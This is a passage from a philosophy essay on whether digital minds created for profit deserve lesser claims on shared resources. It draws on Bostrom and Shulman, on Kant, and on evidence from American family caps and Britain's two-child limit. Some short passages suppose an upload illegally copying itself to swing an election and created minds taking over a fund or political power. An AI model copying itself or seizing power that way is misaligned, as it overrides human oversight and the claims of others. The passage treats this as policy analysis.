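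A mind can also lack the chance to reflect on its desires and make them its own. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft designed to want to fly into the Sun on a three-day scientific mission, where it dies in ecstasy. Second Probe has the same final desire, but it has had a childhood, gone to school and considered other careers. Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe chooses more freely, and that seems right. Someone who could delay Sun Probe's launch would have a good reason to let it consider alternatives first. The reason would be equally good if a factory fault had produced its desire, because Sun Probe would have had just as little time to think.

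That leaves Bales's claim that a creator who plants a desire for selfish reasons impairs the mind's autonomy, whatever the desire is for. Suppose Ash and Birch both love laundry, Ash because of a technician's mistake and Birch because its maker wanted free washing. If Bales is right, Birch has a complaint against its maker that Ash doesn't have against the technician. Bales also thinks autonomy is a central part of a good life, so Birch may be somewhat worse off than Ash. That could give Birch a claim to more help, and certainly wouldn't justify giving Birch less.

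For the neighbours, then, the maker's purpose matters mainly because of the desires it produced and the alternatives it closed off. If they learn that someone profits from Birch's love of laundry, they also have more reason to check whether Birch has ever had the chance to try anything else. But if they find that Ash has never had that chance either, they should offer it to both.

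## Views that give the created mind less

The neighbours can agree that Birch's pain matters as much as Ash's and still want to give Birch a smaller share of the fund, or no vote on how to divide it. A discount view gives a created mind's claims less weight, or gives the mind fewer entitlements, because of how or why someone created it. Giving a mind less could mean any of four things:

- Lower moral status: Birch's pain counts for less than Ash's, for everyone and in every situation.
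- Lower priority for welfare: Birch's pain is as bad as Ash's, but people who can't help both may help Ash first.
- Fewer legal or political entitlements: Birch gets the same repairs as Ash but can't vote, claim a stipend or copy itself.
- Priority for incumbents: the residents keep a protected part of the fund, and both minds have to manage on what remains.

Lower status and lower priority can lead to different actions when two engineers are on duty and nobody has to choose between Ash and Birch. Someone who only gives Birch lower priority will then have it repaired straight away, but someone who thinks Birch has lower status might leave it in mild pain to save the spare engineer a walk, even though they would have the engineer make that walk for Ash.

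Of these views, only the one that gives the mind lower moral status contradicts ontogeny non-discrimination. The others need reasons that aren't about the mind itself, such as deterrence, the danger of a rigged vote, or the plans the neighbours have already made. Priority for incumbents doesn't depend on the creator's purpose, since it treats Birch the same as Ash, who was created by accident.

### Limits on illegally copied minds

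Bostrom and Shulman say a government might limit the political power of illegally mass-copied minds, despite their equal status, to reduce the incentive to make such copies and to limit the damage if someone makes them anyway.

These reasons support different rules. If the worry is damage, it doesn't matter whether the copying was legal. A hundred loyal minds can take over the fund with their creator even if the creator had a permit, and a hundred illegal copies who disagree about everything pose little danger. If the worry is incentives, limiting votes makes sense only against creators who want votes. Someone who illegally copies minds for cheap labour won't mind that the workers can't vote, and may prefer it.

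Reducing the weight of each created mind's vote doesn't help much. To outvote the other 99 residents, the profiteer needs 99 loyal minds if each has a full vote, or 197 if each has half a vote. At 2 units a mind, that raises the cost of control from 198 units to 394, still well within a fund of 1,000. An effective limit has to cap the whole batch's total vote, however many minds are in it.

Bostrom and Shulman point out that minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a collective goal wouldn't fear personal punishment, so the law might have to target the goal or the creator instead. One advantage of capping the batch's votes over other penalties is that it defeats the goal without physically hurting anyone.

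The copies themselves have usually broken no law, but an exception arises when the lawbreaker copied itself. Bostrom and Shulman note that we hold people responsible for what they did years ago, and suggest that closely related instances of an AI might share responsibility in a similar way. If an upload illegally makes 1,000 copies of itself to win an election, each copy remembers deciding to do it. Bostrom and Shulman aren't sure whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. Either way, restricting the whole group to the original's one vote seems fairly mild. This argument doesn't apply to Birch, because somebody else made Birch.

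The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015) quotes the law professor Ryan Calo on a sentient machine that claims rights to both reproduction and representation. Calo asks which one we would take away, "the fundamental right to copy, or the deep, democratic right to participate?" A limit on copying restrains a being that already exists and can plan around the rule, whereas a limit on participation falls on the copies, who couldn't plan around it.

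Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give a reason for changing voting rules that doesn't depend on wrongdoing. They see no clear way to count the persons, and so the votes, in a system that can split and merge like Schwitzgebel's dividing being. If they are right, a clan of 1,000 could have fewer than 1,000 votes without any of its members mattering less. But this reason would also apply to lawful copies, and not to an illegally made mind that can't copy itself.

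Losing the vote is a real loss even for a mind that someone made to get its vote. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an AI with much the same psychology as an adult human, who can't vote, own property or choose to enter a binding contract. She has no say in the laws and economic arrangements that govern her life, and others look after her interests only when doing so happens to be profitable. The minds in the fund example would be worse off than Emma if they couldn't vote, because the residents alone would decide the minds' shares and would keep every unit they took from them.

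A government could restore the vote once the copies showed that they made up their own minds, but it would then have to test citizens for independent thought. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar object to any political test that examines what goes on inside a candidate for citizenship. They have tests for sentience in mind, but a test for independent thought seems at least as intrusive.

Perhaps the minds could have rights that protect them but not rights that give them power over others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says there is a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them, but warns that some rights could make it easier for them to take over. Property and contract rights might even discourage the profiteer. A mind that could move to another host wouldn't have to pay a 60% fee. If competition held the fee to 20%, the profiteer would lose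 money even on a single mind that received a full share. So giving the minds more may deter creators. This wouldn't work with minds who are glad to hand over their money, and it wouldn't solve the problem of votes.

### Those who were there first

Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people." Views of this kind are called person-affecting, because they count only what an act does to people who exist or will exist anyway. Combined with Agar's warning that super-beneficiaries would have the stronger claim to scarce resources, the slogan yields an argument against creating them:

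1. We have duties only to people who exist.
2. Creating super-beneficiaries would harm those people, because the new minds would have strong claims on what they now use.
3. The possible minds lose nothing if nobody creates them, since there will be nobody to suffer the loss.
4. So nobody should create them.

Step 3 no longer applies once the minds are running, because they now exist and are worse off if the residents refuse them. Narveson's slogan then covers them too, since they are among the people whose happiness matters.

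Few people accept the strict person-affecting view. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, it would leave us with no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. A milder version gives existing people some extra weight without ignoring everybody else. But once the created minds exist, they should get the extra weight too. To deny it to them, the residents would have to reserve it for people who were alive before a certain date. The person-affecting view was based on the idea that nobody suffers from never being created, which doesn't support a cut-off date among beings who all exist.

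Priority for incumbents therefore needs some other basis. Shulman and Bostrom consider two:

- On some contractarian theories, which derive moral rules from what people would agree to, humans could claim a larger share because they have more power than the digital minds. The trouble is that the minds could claim the larger share as soon as they had more power.
- Communities may be entitled to put their own members first, much as governments give their own citizens more generous welfare than poorer foreigners. But digital minds who work as administrators, factory workers or personal assistants would be members of the community, arguably more so than humans on the other side of the world.

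Shulman and Bostrom also advise anyone attracted to these arguments to look at how people have used similar ones to justify oppressing other human groups.

A better basis may be that existing residents have made plans. A resident who has lived on 10 units for forty years may have a home and debts that depend on that income, while a mind that started running this morning has neither. Losing 5 units would therefore be worse for the resident than never having had them would be for the mind. This is an ordinary difference in interests, so it doesn't require giving anyone a lower status. The difference fades as people adjust, so it supports reducing the residents' shares gradually over some years, but not a permanent privilege.

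A rule based purely on who came first would also apply to human babies. A child born next year is a newcomer to the fund, and very few people think it should get a smaller share for that reason. The residents could exempt babies because they arrive slowly, but the rule would then depend on the speed of population growth and would also have to exempt digital minds that arrived slowly.

Giving incumbents priority has a practical advantage over giving each new mind less weight, because it guarantees each resident a minimum share. Suppose 100 residents reserve 600 of 1,000 units for themselves, 6 each, and divide the other 400 equally among everyone. If 100 new minds arrive, each resident gets 8 units and each new mind gets 2. However many more arrive, no resident gets less than 6. If the residents instead divided all 1,000 units by weight and counted each new mind as a tenth of a resident, 10,000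 new minds would reduce each resident's share to about 0.9 units.

The shortage then falls on the minds. With 1,000 minds, each gets about 0.36 units, and a mind that needs 1 unit to keep running will stop. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that incumbent humanity should control a significant fraction of all accessible resources and wealth, for example 10%. Ten percent of a 1,000-unit fund would guarantee each resident only 1 unit. In an economy a thousand times larger, the same share would guarantee each resident 1,000 units and still leave 90% for everyone else. Protecting incumbents is easy to defend when resources are plentiful, but residents would mainly want the protection during a shortage.

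### Hardin's pasture and Kant's contraband

People argued about giving newcomers less long before anyone worried about digital minds. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes herdsmen who share a pasture. A herdsman who adds a cow gets all the profit from it but bears only a fraction of the cost of overgrazing, so everyone keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined.

Hardin thought human population growth was a similar problem, with no technical solution. In a welfare state, parents who have more children than they can support pass much of the cost to others. He also worried that a group might deliberately have many children to gain power over its neighbours, which is close to strategic creation. He concluded that freedom to have children becomes disastrous when people combine it with the belief that everyone born has an equal right to the commons.

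The profiteer has the same incentives as the herdsman. For each unit the new minds draw from the fund, the profiteer collects 0.6 in fees and loses only 0.01 as one of 100 residents.

Still, Hardin's argument shows at most that unlimited freedom to reproduce and an equal right to the commons can't both last. People could avoid the disaster by giving up either one. Hardin himself wanted to restrict reproduction, through rules that people agree to impose on one another. That view is about what creators may do, and it doesn't imply that a child who has already been born should get less. The comparison with the pasture makes this easy to overlook because Hardin treats the cows as property, so removing one is a loss to its owner, whereas a surplus child has a claim of its own.

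Kant's *Doctrine of Right* (1797), which also says that parents owe their children care, contains a much harsher precedent. Discussing how the state should punish an unmarried mother who kills her newborn to preserve her honour, Kant writes that a child born outside marriage has "stolen into the commonwealth (like contraband merchandise)" (translation quoted in Govedarica 2025, *The Problem of Infanticide in The Metaphysics of Morals*). On his argument, the state can therefore ignore the child's existence, and so also its destruction.

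Most commentators have taken this to be Kant's own opinion, and several have been appalled by it. Timmermann (2022), in *The Quandary of Infanticide in Kant's 'Doctrine of Right'*, argues that Kant is stating the case for leniency as his opponent Cesare Beccaria would make it, before rejecting it. Beccaria was an Italian legal reformer who wanted to abolish the death penalty. Timmermann's evidence includes the following:

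- Kant writes only that the mother "seems" to be in a state of nature, where no law applies. He separates the passage from his own conclusion with long dashes, and the conclusion is that unlawful killing must still carry the death penalty.
- The passage contradicts itself. It treats the killing as a lesser crime that the state may punish, but also as something that happens outside the law altogether.
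- Beccaria had described people who are about to lose their honour as returning briefly to the state of nature.
- Earlier in the same work, Kant holds that the state may make citizens pay to keep abandoned children alive, even though these children are an unwelcome addition to it. He considers taxing wealthy unmarried people to do this.

The dashes are weak evidence, but the passage on abandoned children is hard to explain on the usual reading, because a state that can ignore a child's destruction would have no grounds for taxing people to prevent it. Timmermann credits Reinhard Brandt with an earlier version of this interpretation, and Govedarica also attributes the contraband argument to Beccaria.

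The contraband argument is a bad one, whether or not Kant held it. David Sussman, who thinks Kant did, objects that it would also deny basic protection to a foreigner whom kidnappers had carried across the border. The same objection applies to created minds, since they didn't sneak in either. Minds created by a profiteer resemble contraband only in how they arrived. Seizing a smuggler's brandy harms only the smuggler, but denying these minds protection would harm the minds themselves.

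### How large the discount has to be

The neighbours might drop the idea that the minds deserve less and defend a discount only as a deterrent. Let *w* be the weight of each new mind's claim on the fund, where a resident's claim has weight 1. There are *n* new minds, *N* residents and *F* units in the fund. Each mind costs *c* units to make, and the creator takes a fraction *k* of what the minds receive.

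Together the new minds get *F* × *nw*/(*N* + *nw*). The creator keeps *k* of this and, as one of the *N* residents, bears 1/*N* of it as a loss. So the creator's gain is:

(*k* − 1/*N*) × *F* × *nw*/(*N* + *nw*) − *cn*

With 100 residents, 1,000 units, a cost of 2 units per mind and a fee of 60%, a profiteer who creates 100 minds gains 95 units at full weight, as before, but loses about 3 at half weight. The profiteer can still gain at half weight by creating fewer minds. Creating 10 gains about 8 units, and creating 43 gains about 18.

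| Weight of each new mind | Most profitable number | Creator's gain | Each resident's share | Each new mind's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 103 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 0.75 | 65 | 63 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 18 | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| 0.4 | 22 | 4 | 9.2 | 3.7 |
| 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 10 | none exist |

To stop all creation, the residents have to make even the first mind unprofitable, which requires a weight below about 0.34. A milder reduction helps the residents, but the profiteer still makes money, and some minds are still created and get less than an equal share.

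The necessary discount also depends on how much it costs to make a mind. If the cost falls from 2 units to 0.1, each new mind's weight has to be below about 0.017, a weight at which nearly sixty new minds count as much as one resident. Residents who began with a moderate discount would have to keep increasing it as the technology improved, until they gave the new minds almost no weight.

The formula also assumes a creator who wants money and can do the calculation. The lonely resident takes no fee and has already accepted a loss of 205 units. A lower weight would do little to discourage such a creator, but the minds would still receive less.

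### Announcing a rule and applying it

Suppose the residents announce that each new mind will count a third as much as a resident. If the profiteer believes them, the profiteer won't create any, and nobody will have to go without what they need.

Suppose someone makes 100 minds anyway. Under the rule, each mind gets 2.5 units instead of 5, while each resident keeps 7.5. Withholding the other 2.5 units can't prevent these minds from being created, because they already exist. The central objection to deterrent discounts is that applying such a rule may be cruel even if it is the best rule to announce.

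The residents might plan to announce the rule and then relent. But creators would learn to expect this, and they could make relenting more likely by creating minds so badly off that, as Chappell's example suggests, nobody could decently refuse them. The threat works only if the residents can commit to doing something they will think is wrong when the time comes.

A defender could say that all punishment is like this, since jailing a burglar doesn't undo the burglary. But on Timmermann's account of Kant's theory of punishment, which follows the legal scholar Sharon Byrd, the state threatens punishment to deter people and may carry out the threat only against someone who has broken the law. The burglar knew of the threat and took the risk, whereas Birch has broken no law and didn't exist when the residents made their threat.

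Shulman and Bostrom raise a related problem about dividing resources between humans and digital minds. An arrangement that looks attractive to everyone beforehand may still be wrong to carry out afterwards. They propose asking whether we would accept the same treatment of biological beings in similar circumstances. Hardly anyone would halve a baby's food because its parents had the baby to collect benefits, although some governments have made milder cuts in family support to influence parents.

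### Ransom and slave redemption

People sometimes accept rules that hurt innocent victims. A government that refuses to pay ransoms gives kidnappers less reason to seize its citizens, but a hostage may die as a result. If that policy is defensible, perhaps a deterrent discount is too.

But refusing to pay ransoms protects the people kidnappers would otherwise have seized next. Refusing created minds a share of the fund protects the incumbents' shares, but the minds creators would otherwise have made next don't benefit from never existing, unless their lives would have been miserable.

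A citizen can also support a no-ransom policy out of self-interest, because it makes her less likely to be taken hostage. Created minds don't have that reason to support a discount on their moral claims. They would not exist if the discount had deterred their creators, and their claims are the ones that count for less when it fails to.

Moreover, the kidnapper holds the hostage and threatens her life, whereas the residents control the fund and would themselves be withholding the money. They are more like a hospital that turns away a freed hostage because her kidnapper collects royalties on the drugs she needs. The royalties are a good reason to go after the kidnapper's income, but they don't justify leaving her untreated.

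Buying slaves in order to free them raises the opposite worry, that helping victims may lead to more victims. Appiah and Bunzl, in *Buying Freedom*, collected essays on this practice, which people call slave redemption. One of them is by the economists Dean Karlan and Alan Krueger. Rogers and Swinnerton (2004), in *Slave Redemption When it Takes Time to Redeem Slaves*, summarise Karlan and Krueger's model:

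1. Redeemers enter the market and drive up the price of slaves.
2. At the higher price, slaveholders keep fewer slaves.
3. The higher price also leads raiders to capture more people.
4. Fewer people remain in slavery, but more people have spent some time in it.

*Slave Redemption When the Supply Curve Is Not Perfectly Inelastic*, a textbook example, works through this with invented numbers. Before the redeemers arrive, there are 1,000 slaves at $15 each. The redeemers' purchases raise the price to $30. At that price, slaveholders want only 600 slaves, while traffickers supply 2,200. The redeemers free the other 1,600, but 1,200 of them would never have been slaves without the extra demand. The number of people left in slavery falls by 400.

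The result depends on how hard it is to capture more people. If raiders could capture any number at the same cost per person, the price wouldn't rise and slaveholders would keep as many slaves as before, so raiders would capture one more person for every person the redeemers freed. Software is close to this case, since the thousandth copy of a mind may cost no more than the first. If the residents promise every new mind a share, the supply of new minds may keep growing as long as a share covers the cost of making one.

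Rogers and Swinnerton show that this effect can be hard to detect. In their model, raiders have to wait for a buyer. When redeemers arrive, raiders sell their captives sooner, so raiding becomes more profitable even if the price stays the same. Some defenders of redemption in Sudan pointed out that slaves still sold for about $50 after foreign redeemers arrived. On this model, raiders could have been capturing more people even though the price was steady. Similarly, the profiteer's fee could stay at 60% while the number of minds doubled, so the residents would have to count the minds to know whether their generosity was producing more of them.

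Rogers and Swinnerton think that any verdict on redemption depends heavily on what the extra captives go through during and just after capture. Capture is a terrible harm, even to someone who is soon freed. An extra created mind, however, may be glad to live, and then the harm falls on the neighbours who have to share with it. Giving out shares is therefore much less likely to hurt the extra minds than redemption is to hurt the extra captives, but the neighbours could lose far more than they expected.

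### Rare use and innocent neighbours

Defenders of a discount can reply that a credible rule would seldom be applied. Suppose that giving new minds a third of a resident's weight deters creators from making nine out of ten batches of 100. Averaged over all the batches that creators would have made without the rule, the new minds lose 25 units per batch compared with equal shares, and the neighbours avoid losing about 470. Judged in advance, that seems worthwhile, at least to anyone who doesn't count unlived good lives as a loss.

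Once the creators who want fees and believe the threat have stopped making minds, however, those who remain will include lonely people, careless technicians, and people who want something other than money. The rule will then mostly hurt minds like Ash, whom nobody made for profit.

The residents could exempt minds whose creators had no selfish purpose. But creators who wanted profit would then have a reason to claim they had acted out of loneliness, and officials would have to decide who was lying. Two minds running the same program might get 5 units and 2.5 units because one creator was more convincing in an interview. Whether the creator charged a fee would be better evidence, but a creator who had made minds that were happy to give their money away wouldn't need to charge one.

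The other reply is that the neighbours are innocent too. Calling it cruel to give the minds' claims less weight can make it sound as if honouring those claims burdens no one.

This reply is right about the neighbours, and it explains why no arrangement that leaves the creator out can be fair to everybody. It is a reason to count the neighbours' losses fully, which may mean reducing their shares slowly or guaranteeing them enough to live on. But if both groups are innocent, innocence can't justify giving one group three times the weight of the other. The reply also applies equally when the lonely resident's minds arrive, so it doesn't support treating the profiteer's minds worse.

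Unlike the minds, the neighbours also had a chance to act before anyone switched the machines on. They could have restricted the creation of new minds, or required the profiteer to put up the money for them first.

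## What happened when governments cut support for children to influence parents

Governments have rarely asked parents to put up money before having a child, but some have told low-income parents that they will get no extra support for another child. These policies are the closest real equivalent of a deterrent discount, because they withhold support from a child's household in response to a parent's decision to have that child. Researchers have measured their effects on births and family hardship.

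### American family caps

Until the 1990s, the main American cash welfare benefit for poor families with children rose with each new baby. Under a family cap, a mother who was already receiving welfare when she conceived got no increase for the new child. In October 1992, New Jersey introduced the first cap, which cost a family $102 a month for a second child and $64 for a third. Kearney (2004), in *Is There an Effect of Incremental Welfare Benefits on Fertility Behavior?*, counts 18 states that ended the increase completely and five that changed it, for example by paying only part.

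Supporters argued that the increase encouraged women on welfare to have more children. They also thought it unfair to working couples, whose wages don't go up when they have a baby.

New Jersey tested its cap with an experiment in which officials were supposed to assign women on welfare at random to either the cap or the old rules. Michael Camasso and colleagues at Rutgers University compared the two groups and reported that births fell by 9% among longer-term recipients and 12% among new applicants, and that abortions rose. Arkansas ran a similar experiment between 1994 and 1997, and its evaluators found no statistical difference in births.

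Kearney gives several reasons to distrust both experiments. Many of the women didn't know which rules applied to them. In New Jersey, more than a quarter of caseworkers admitted using their own judgment when assigning women to groups, so the assignment wasn't really random. Both evaluations also counted only births to women on welfare. If the cap led a woman who wanted a large family to get a job instead of claiming welfare, the count would fall even though she had just as many children.

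Kearney avoided this last problem by counting all births to women aged 15 to 34 from 1989 to 1998, whether or not they claimed welfare. She compared how births changed in states that introduced a cap with how they changed elsewhere, allowing for unemployment, other welfare reforms and each state's existing trend. Her best estimate of the caps' effect was a 0.2% rise in births, with a margin of error from a 0.8% fall to a 1.1% rise.

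This doesn't quite refute the New Jersey result, because most women of that age will never claim welfare. If women on welfare had one in twenty of these births, a 9% fall among them would reduce the total by less than 0.5%, too little for Kearney to detect. Her results for smaller groups are a better test. About 62% of unmarried black women in their twenties and early thirties who hadn't finished high school received welfare, so a 9% fall among recipients should have cut births in this group by over 5%. Instead, second and later births rose by about 6%, and by a similar amount among white women in the same position. Kearney can't explain these increases, and whatever caused them could also be hiding a small fall.

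*Family Cap Provisions and Changes in Births and Abortions* suggests another reason studies disagree. Births fell more, and abortions rose more, among high-risk women who already had a child than among similar women who didn't, both in states with caps and in states that reformed welfare without one. A researcher who looked only at states with caps could easily have credited the cap with changes that came from the other reforms.

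The caps probably had little effect on births, but they certainly reduced the income of families who had another child anyway. Several states have since repealed them, including California in 2016 and New Jersey in 2020.

### Britain's two-child limit

In 2015, the British government announced that means-tested benefits, which depend on a family's income, would no longer include a payment for a third or later child. The rule applied to children born on or after 6 April 2017 and initially cost a family about £2,800 a year for each child affected. The London School of Economics found only three other European countries that limited support by family size (Spain, Romania and Cyprus), and they set the limit at three or four children.

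The government said it introduced the limit to save money and to make families on benefits face "the same financial choices" about having children as families who supported themselves through work. *Making work pay?*, by Reader, Andersen and colleagues, notes that the government also expected the limit to encourage parents in larger families to work. The government's impact assessment said people might have fewer children, but it later told a parliamentary committee that it wasn't trying to limit how many they had.

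The fairness argument is serious, and it holds even if nobody has fewer babies. A couple on modest wages who decide they can't afford a third child may reasonably ask why their taxes should pay for somebody else's. But the limit was a clumsy way to answer them. A couple could have a third child in 2019 while both had good jobs, lose those jobs in 2022, and get nothing for that child. An American family cap would not have affected them, because they weren't on welfare at conception. Many affected parents were also working. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit claimants statistics on the two child limit policy, April 2026* (2026), 58% of affected households had earnings.

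There were four exceptions, mostly for cases where the parents hadn't chosen to have another child of their own. They covered extra children in a multiple birth, some adopted children, some children living with relatives or other carers, and children conceived without consent, including through rape or in a controlling or coercive relationship. A mother who claimed this last exception usually needed a professional, such as a doctor or social worker, to confirm that her account fitted the rules. In April 2026, 4,140 households had this exception.

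The exception is humane towards the mothers, but it shows that the limit treated children with the same needs differently because of how they were conceived. One household could receive money for its third child because the mother had been raped, while the household next door received nothing for its third child because the mother had chosen to get pregnant or her contraception had failed.

### The effect on births in Britain

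Reader, Portes and Patrick (2022), in *Does Cutting Child Benefits Reduce Fertility in Larger Families?*, studied births in England and Wales from 2015 to 2019. Birth rates were already falling, so they couldn't simply compare the years before and after the limit. They used what economists call a triple difference:

1. They measured how the chance of having another child changed among women in low-income occupations who already had two or more children.
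2. They subtracted the change among women in better-paid occupations with two or more children, in case larger families were going out of fashion.
3. They made the same comparison between low-income and better-off women with one child or none, whom the limit didn't affect, and subtracted that too, in case something else was happening to poorer women.

The remaining fall in the yearly chance of having another child was 0.36 percentage points, about 5% of the usual rate, or 5,600 births a year.

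The result depends on how the researchers identified low-income women, because the fall disappeared when they used receipt of benefits instead of occupation. They prefer the occupational measure because the mix of women claiming benefits changed over the period, and having a child can itself make a family eligible. A third method, using only birth records, showed no sudden drop in April 2017. It did show a change in trend, but this came mainly from the better-off families used for comparison. The published version of the study, *Does cutting child benefits reduce fertility in larger families?* (Reader, Portes and Patrick, 2025), added a method that compares births on either side of a cut-off date, and concluded that there was "little to no decline". A 5% fall is therefore best treated as a high estimate.

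Parents elsewhere have reacted more strongly to money. When the British government made benefits more generous in 1999, births rose by around 15% among the couples most affected, though that estimate is very uncertain. In Quebec, a payment to parents of newborns had large effects, particularly on better-off families. Most of this research concerns increases, and people may respond differently to cuts. But *Reversing fertility decline in Japan with foreign pro-natalist policies, 1990–2035* reports that births in Spain rose by 4.7% after the government introduced a payment of €2,500 per baby, and fell by 5.7% when it cancelled the payment. Engle, Pang and Zhou (2026), in *Asymmetric Fertility Elasticities*, warn that temporary subsidies may backfire when governments withdraw them.

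So cuts do sometimes affect births. The British limit may have had so little effect because many parents hadn't heard of it. In one set of interviews, about half of the affected parents didn't know about the limit when they conceived. The interviews couldn't include parents whom the limit had deterred from having a third child, so the proportion of all parents who didn't know about it was probably lower. Some of those interviewed also said their religious beliefs mattered more to them than the money.

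### Births prevented and children in poverty

The Department for Work and Pensions' *Removing the two-child limit on Universal Credit* (2025) estimates that about 300,000 children were in poverty in 2025–26 because of the limit, and that the number would have reached 450,000 by 2029–30. Poverty here means living on less than 60% of the typical household income after housing costs. The independent Resolution Foundation's *Rate of child poverty set to fall over the Parliament* (2025) put the 2029–30 figure at 425,000.

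If the limit prevented 5,600 births in each of its nine years, it prevented about 50,000 in total. That is about six children in poverty by the end for every birth prevented. The comparison is rough because the poverty estimate covers the whole United Kingdom and comes from a model that leaves out changes in people's behaviour. But 5,600 is a high estimate, so the true number of children in poverty per birth prevented may well be higher.

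The 300,000 also includes children born before the limit. A family that gets nothing for its third child has to feed all three from the same income, so there is less for the older two as well. In April 2026, 1.7 million children lived in households that received no payment for at least one child.

LSE describes one interviewee, Amanda, a recent graphic design graduate who sold the equipment she needed to start a business because she couldn't meet her family's basic needs. Another mother, Daneen, said the strain had damaged her mental health and left her unable to think about working. *The two-child limit* (2025), which combines the results of a five-year study, concludes that the policy didn't substantially reduce births or help parents into work, and that the poverty it caused harmed mothers' mental health. Mari found that after a smaller cut to child benefits in the Netherlands, mothers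 in larger families worked less and earned less in the long run.

Parliament repealed the limit in March 2026, with effect from 6 April. Mahmood (2026), in *New stats show 300,000 children have been lifted from poverty*, reports a charity's claim that the repeal has already lifted that many children out of poverty. The number matches the government's first-year forecast, and Mahmood doesn't explain how the charity got it, so it may not be an independent count.

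*Tories vow to ‘save £36bn from welfare’ and reinstate two-child benefit cap* (Self, 2026) reports that the opposition Conservatives promised in November to bring back the two-child limit. YouGov's *Would Britons support reintroducing the two child benefit cap?* found that 61% of the public were in favour, though few people connected the limit with child poverty.

### Punishing children for what their parents did

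American courts have sometimes stopped governments from treating children worse because of their parents' conduct. In *Weber v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co.* (1972), a Louisiana man had died of injuries from work. He left four children from his marriage and two with another woman, one of them born after his death. Louisiana gave the children of the marriage priority for compensation, which left nothing for the other two. The state said it was protecting marriage.

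The Supreme Court struck the rule down. Justice Powell wrote that "no child is responsible for his birth", and that penalising the child was an unjust and ineffective way to deter the parent.

In *Plyler v. Doe* (1982), the Court also struck down, by five votes to four, a Texas law that withheld school funding for children who had entered the country illegally and allowed school districts to turn them away. Justice Brennan wrote that even if a state found it useful to control adults by acting against their children, doing so "does not comport with fundamental conceptions of justice."

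Later rulings applied this principle narrowly. In *Lalli v. Lalli* (1978), the Supreme Court let New York require a court order, made during the father's lifetime, before a child born outside marriage could inherit from him. Robert Lalli had no such order, so he inherited nothing, even though his father had openly acknowledged him. The Court accepted the rule as a way to prevent false claims. In *Kadrmas v. Dickinson Public Schools* (1988), it refused to extend *Plyler* to a poor family who couldn't pay for the school bus, partly because nobody was penalising the child for a parent's illegal conduct.

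Courts also upheld the family caps despite this principle. In *C.K. v. New Jersey* (1996), a federal appeals court upheld New Jersey's cap. The trial judge had reasoned that the cap didn't punish the new child, who could still share the family's existing grant, and that it put families on welfare in the same position as working families who get no pay rise for a baby. The state's supreme court also upheld it in 2003. *The two-child limit for benefits in the Supreme Court* (Machin, 2021) discusses a similar challenge in Britain, in which parents and children argued that the two-child limit violated their human rights. The judges unanimously rejected the claim, largely because they thought Parliament should decide how to balance the interests of children against those of taxpayers.

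These courts relied on a distinction between taking something away from a child and declining to pay more, but that distinction is weaker than it looks. New Jersey paid for a baby conceived the month before its mother first claimed welfare, but not for one conceived the month after. The two babies had the same needs and differed only in whether their mothers were already claiming welfare when they were conceived. The courts may still have been right that elected politicians should make these decisions, but that doesn't make the decisions fair to the child conceived later.

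### What carries over to created minds

The evidence on births is a poor guide to how a profiteer would respond to a discount. The British limit removed the entire payment for a third child but prevented at most about one birth in twenty. Most parents don't have children for the money, a benefit payment seldom covers what a child costs, and many parents learn the rules only after they conceive. A firm that copies minds for fees would read the rules first and stop when the fees no longer covered its costs. In the fund example, counting each new mind's claim at a third of a resident's stopped the profiteer completely.

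So the failure of deterrent discounts with parents doesn't show that they would fail with firms. But firms also have ways around a rule that parents don't. A firm that learned of a cut-off date could make a million minds the week before. It could also move its machines to a country with no discount, if the minds could still claim from the fund. Nobody has evidence about how firms would behave, because no firm has yet faced such a rule.

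The evidence about who gets hurt is more useful because it doesn't depend on why people have children. Withholding support from an existing child or mind leaves it with less, whatever its creator's motives. Discounting moral claims would also harm minds like Ash, since the technician who made Ash by accident was no more likely to be deterred than the parents who had never heard of the limit.

How much of the loss reaches the mind depends on its arrangement with its creator. If the profiteer takes 60% of whatever the minds receive, the profiteer loses 0.6 and the minds lose 0.4 for each unit the neighbours withhold. If the profiteer instead charges each mind a flat hosting fee of 3 units, and the discount reduces each mind's share from 5 units to 2.5, the minds can no longer pay for the machines they run on. Parents often go without to protect their children from a cut, and British children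 still had free schools and healthcare, but a created mind might have nothing except its share of the fund.

An exemption for minds made by accident would also be harder to check than the British exception for children conceived by rape, because most of the evidence would be in the records of the firm that would benefit.

Justice Powell objected that penalising children was both ineffective and unjust. If firms respond strongly to incentives, the first objection may not apply to created minds. The second still would, because Birch is no more responsible for being made than the two children in Louisiana were for being born outside marriage.

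## Views that make the creator pay

On a creator-pays view, the created mind keeps its full claims and the creator pays for meeting them. The neighbours could bill the resident who made Birch and still give Ash and Birch the same repairs and the same share of the fund. Any argument about money would then be between that resident and the neighbours, who would still have to decide what the bill should cover.

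### Caring for a mind and adding a claimant

In *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children*, Olsaretti separates two costs of having children. The costs of care are the time, effort and materials needed to raise a child. The costs of added members are what other people give up to meet the claims the child will have as an adult, such as a claim to a fair share of income and wealth.

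Human parents mostly notice the cost of care. Magnusson (2018), in *Parental Justice and the Kids Pay View*, cites a British estimate of £229,251 for raising a child to the age of 21, or about 29% of a typical two-parent family's income. For software minds, care may be the smaller part of the total cost. The 100 minds in the fund example cost 200 units to make and arrive as adults. If each uses 1 unit of electricity, running them costs another 100. The neighbours lose 495 units only because there are 100 more claimants. They would lose just as much if making a mind became twenty times cheaper.

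A profiteer could therefore pay for all the hardware and electricity and give the minds whatever special care creators owe them, without making up any of this loss.

### Vallentyne on what creators owe

Vallentyne's *Equality and the Duties of Procreators* (2002) offers a theory that covers both costs. He mainly discusses human children, but thinks the issues are basically the same for creating any being with moral standing, such as an animal that someone breeds or makes in a laboratory.

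He assumes that everyone has a limited duty to make people's prospects of a good life more equal, and that children benefit from this duty like anyone else. Creators also have three special duties to the beings they create:

- They must not create a being if there is an unacceptable risk that its initial life prospects will be negative.
- If the risk was acceptable only because they expected to do certain things, such as look after the being, they must do enough of those things.
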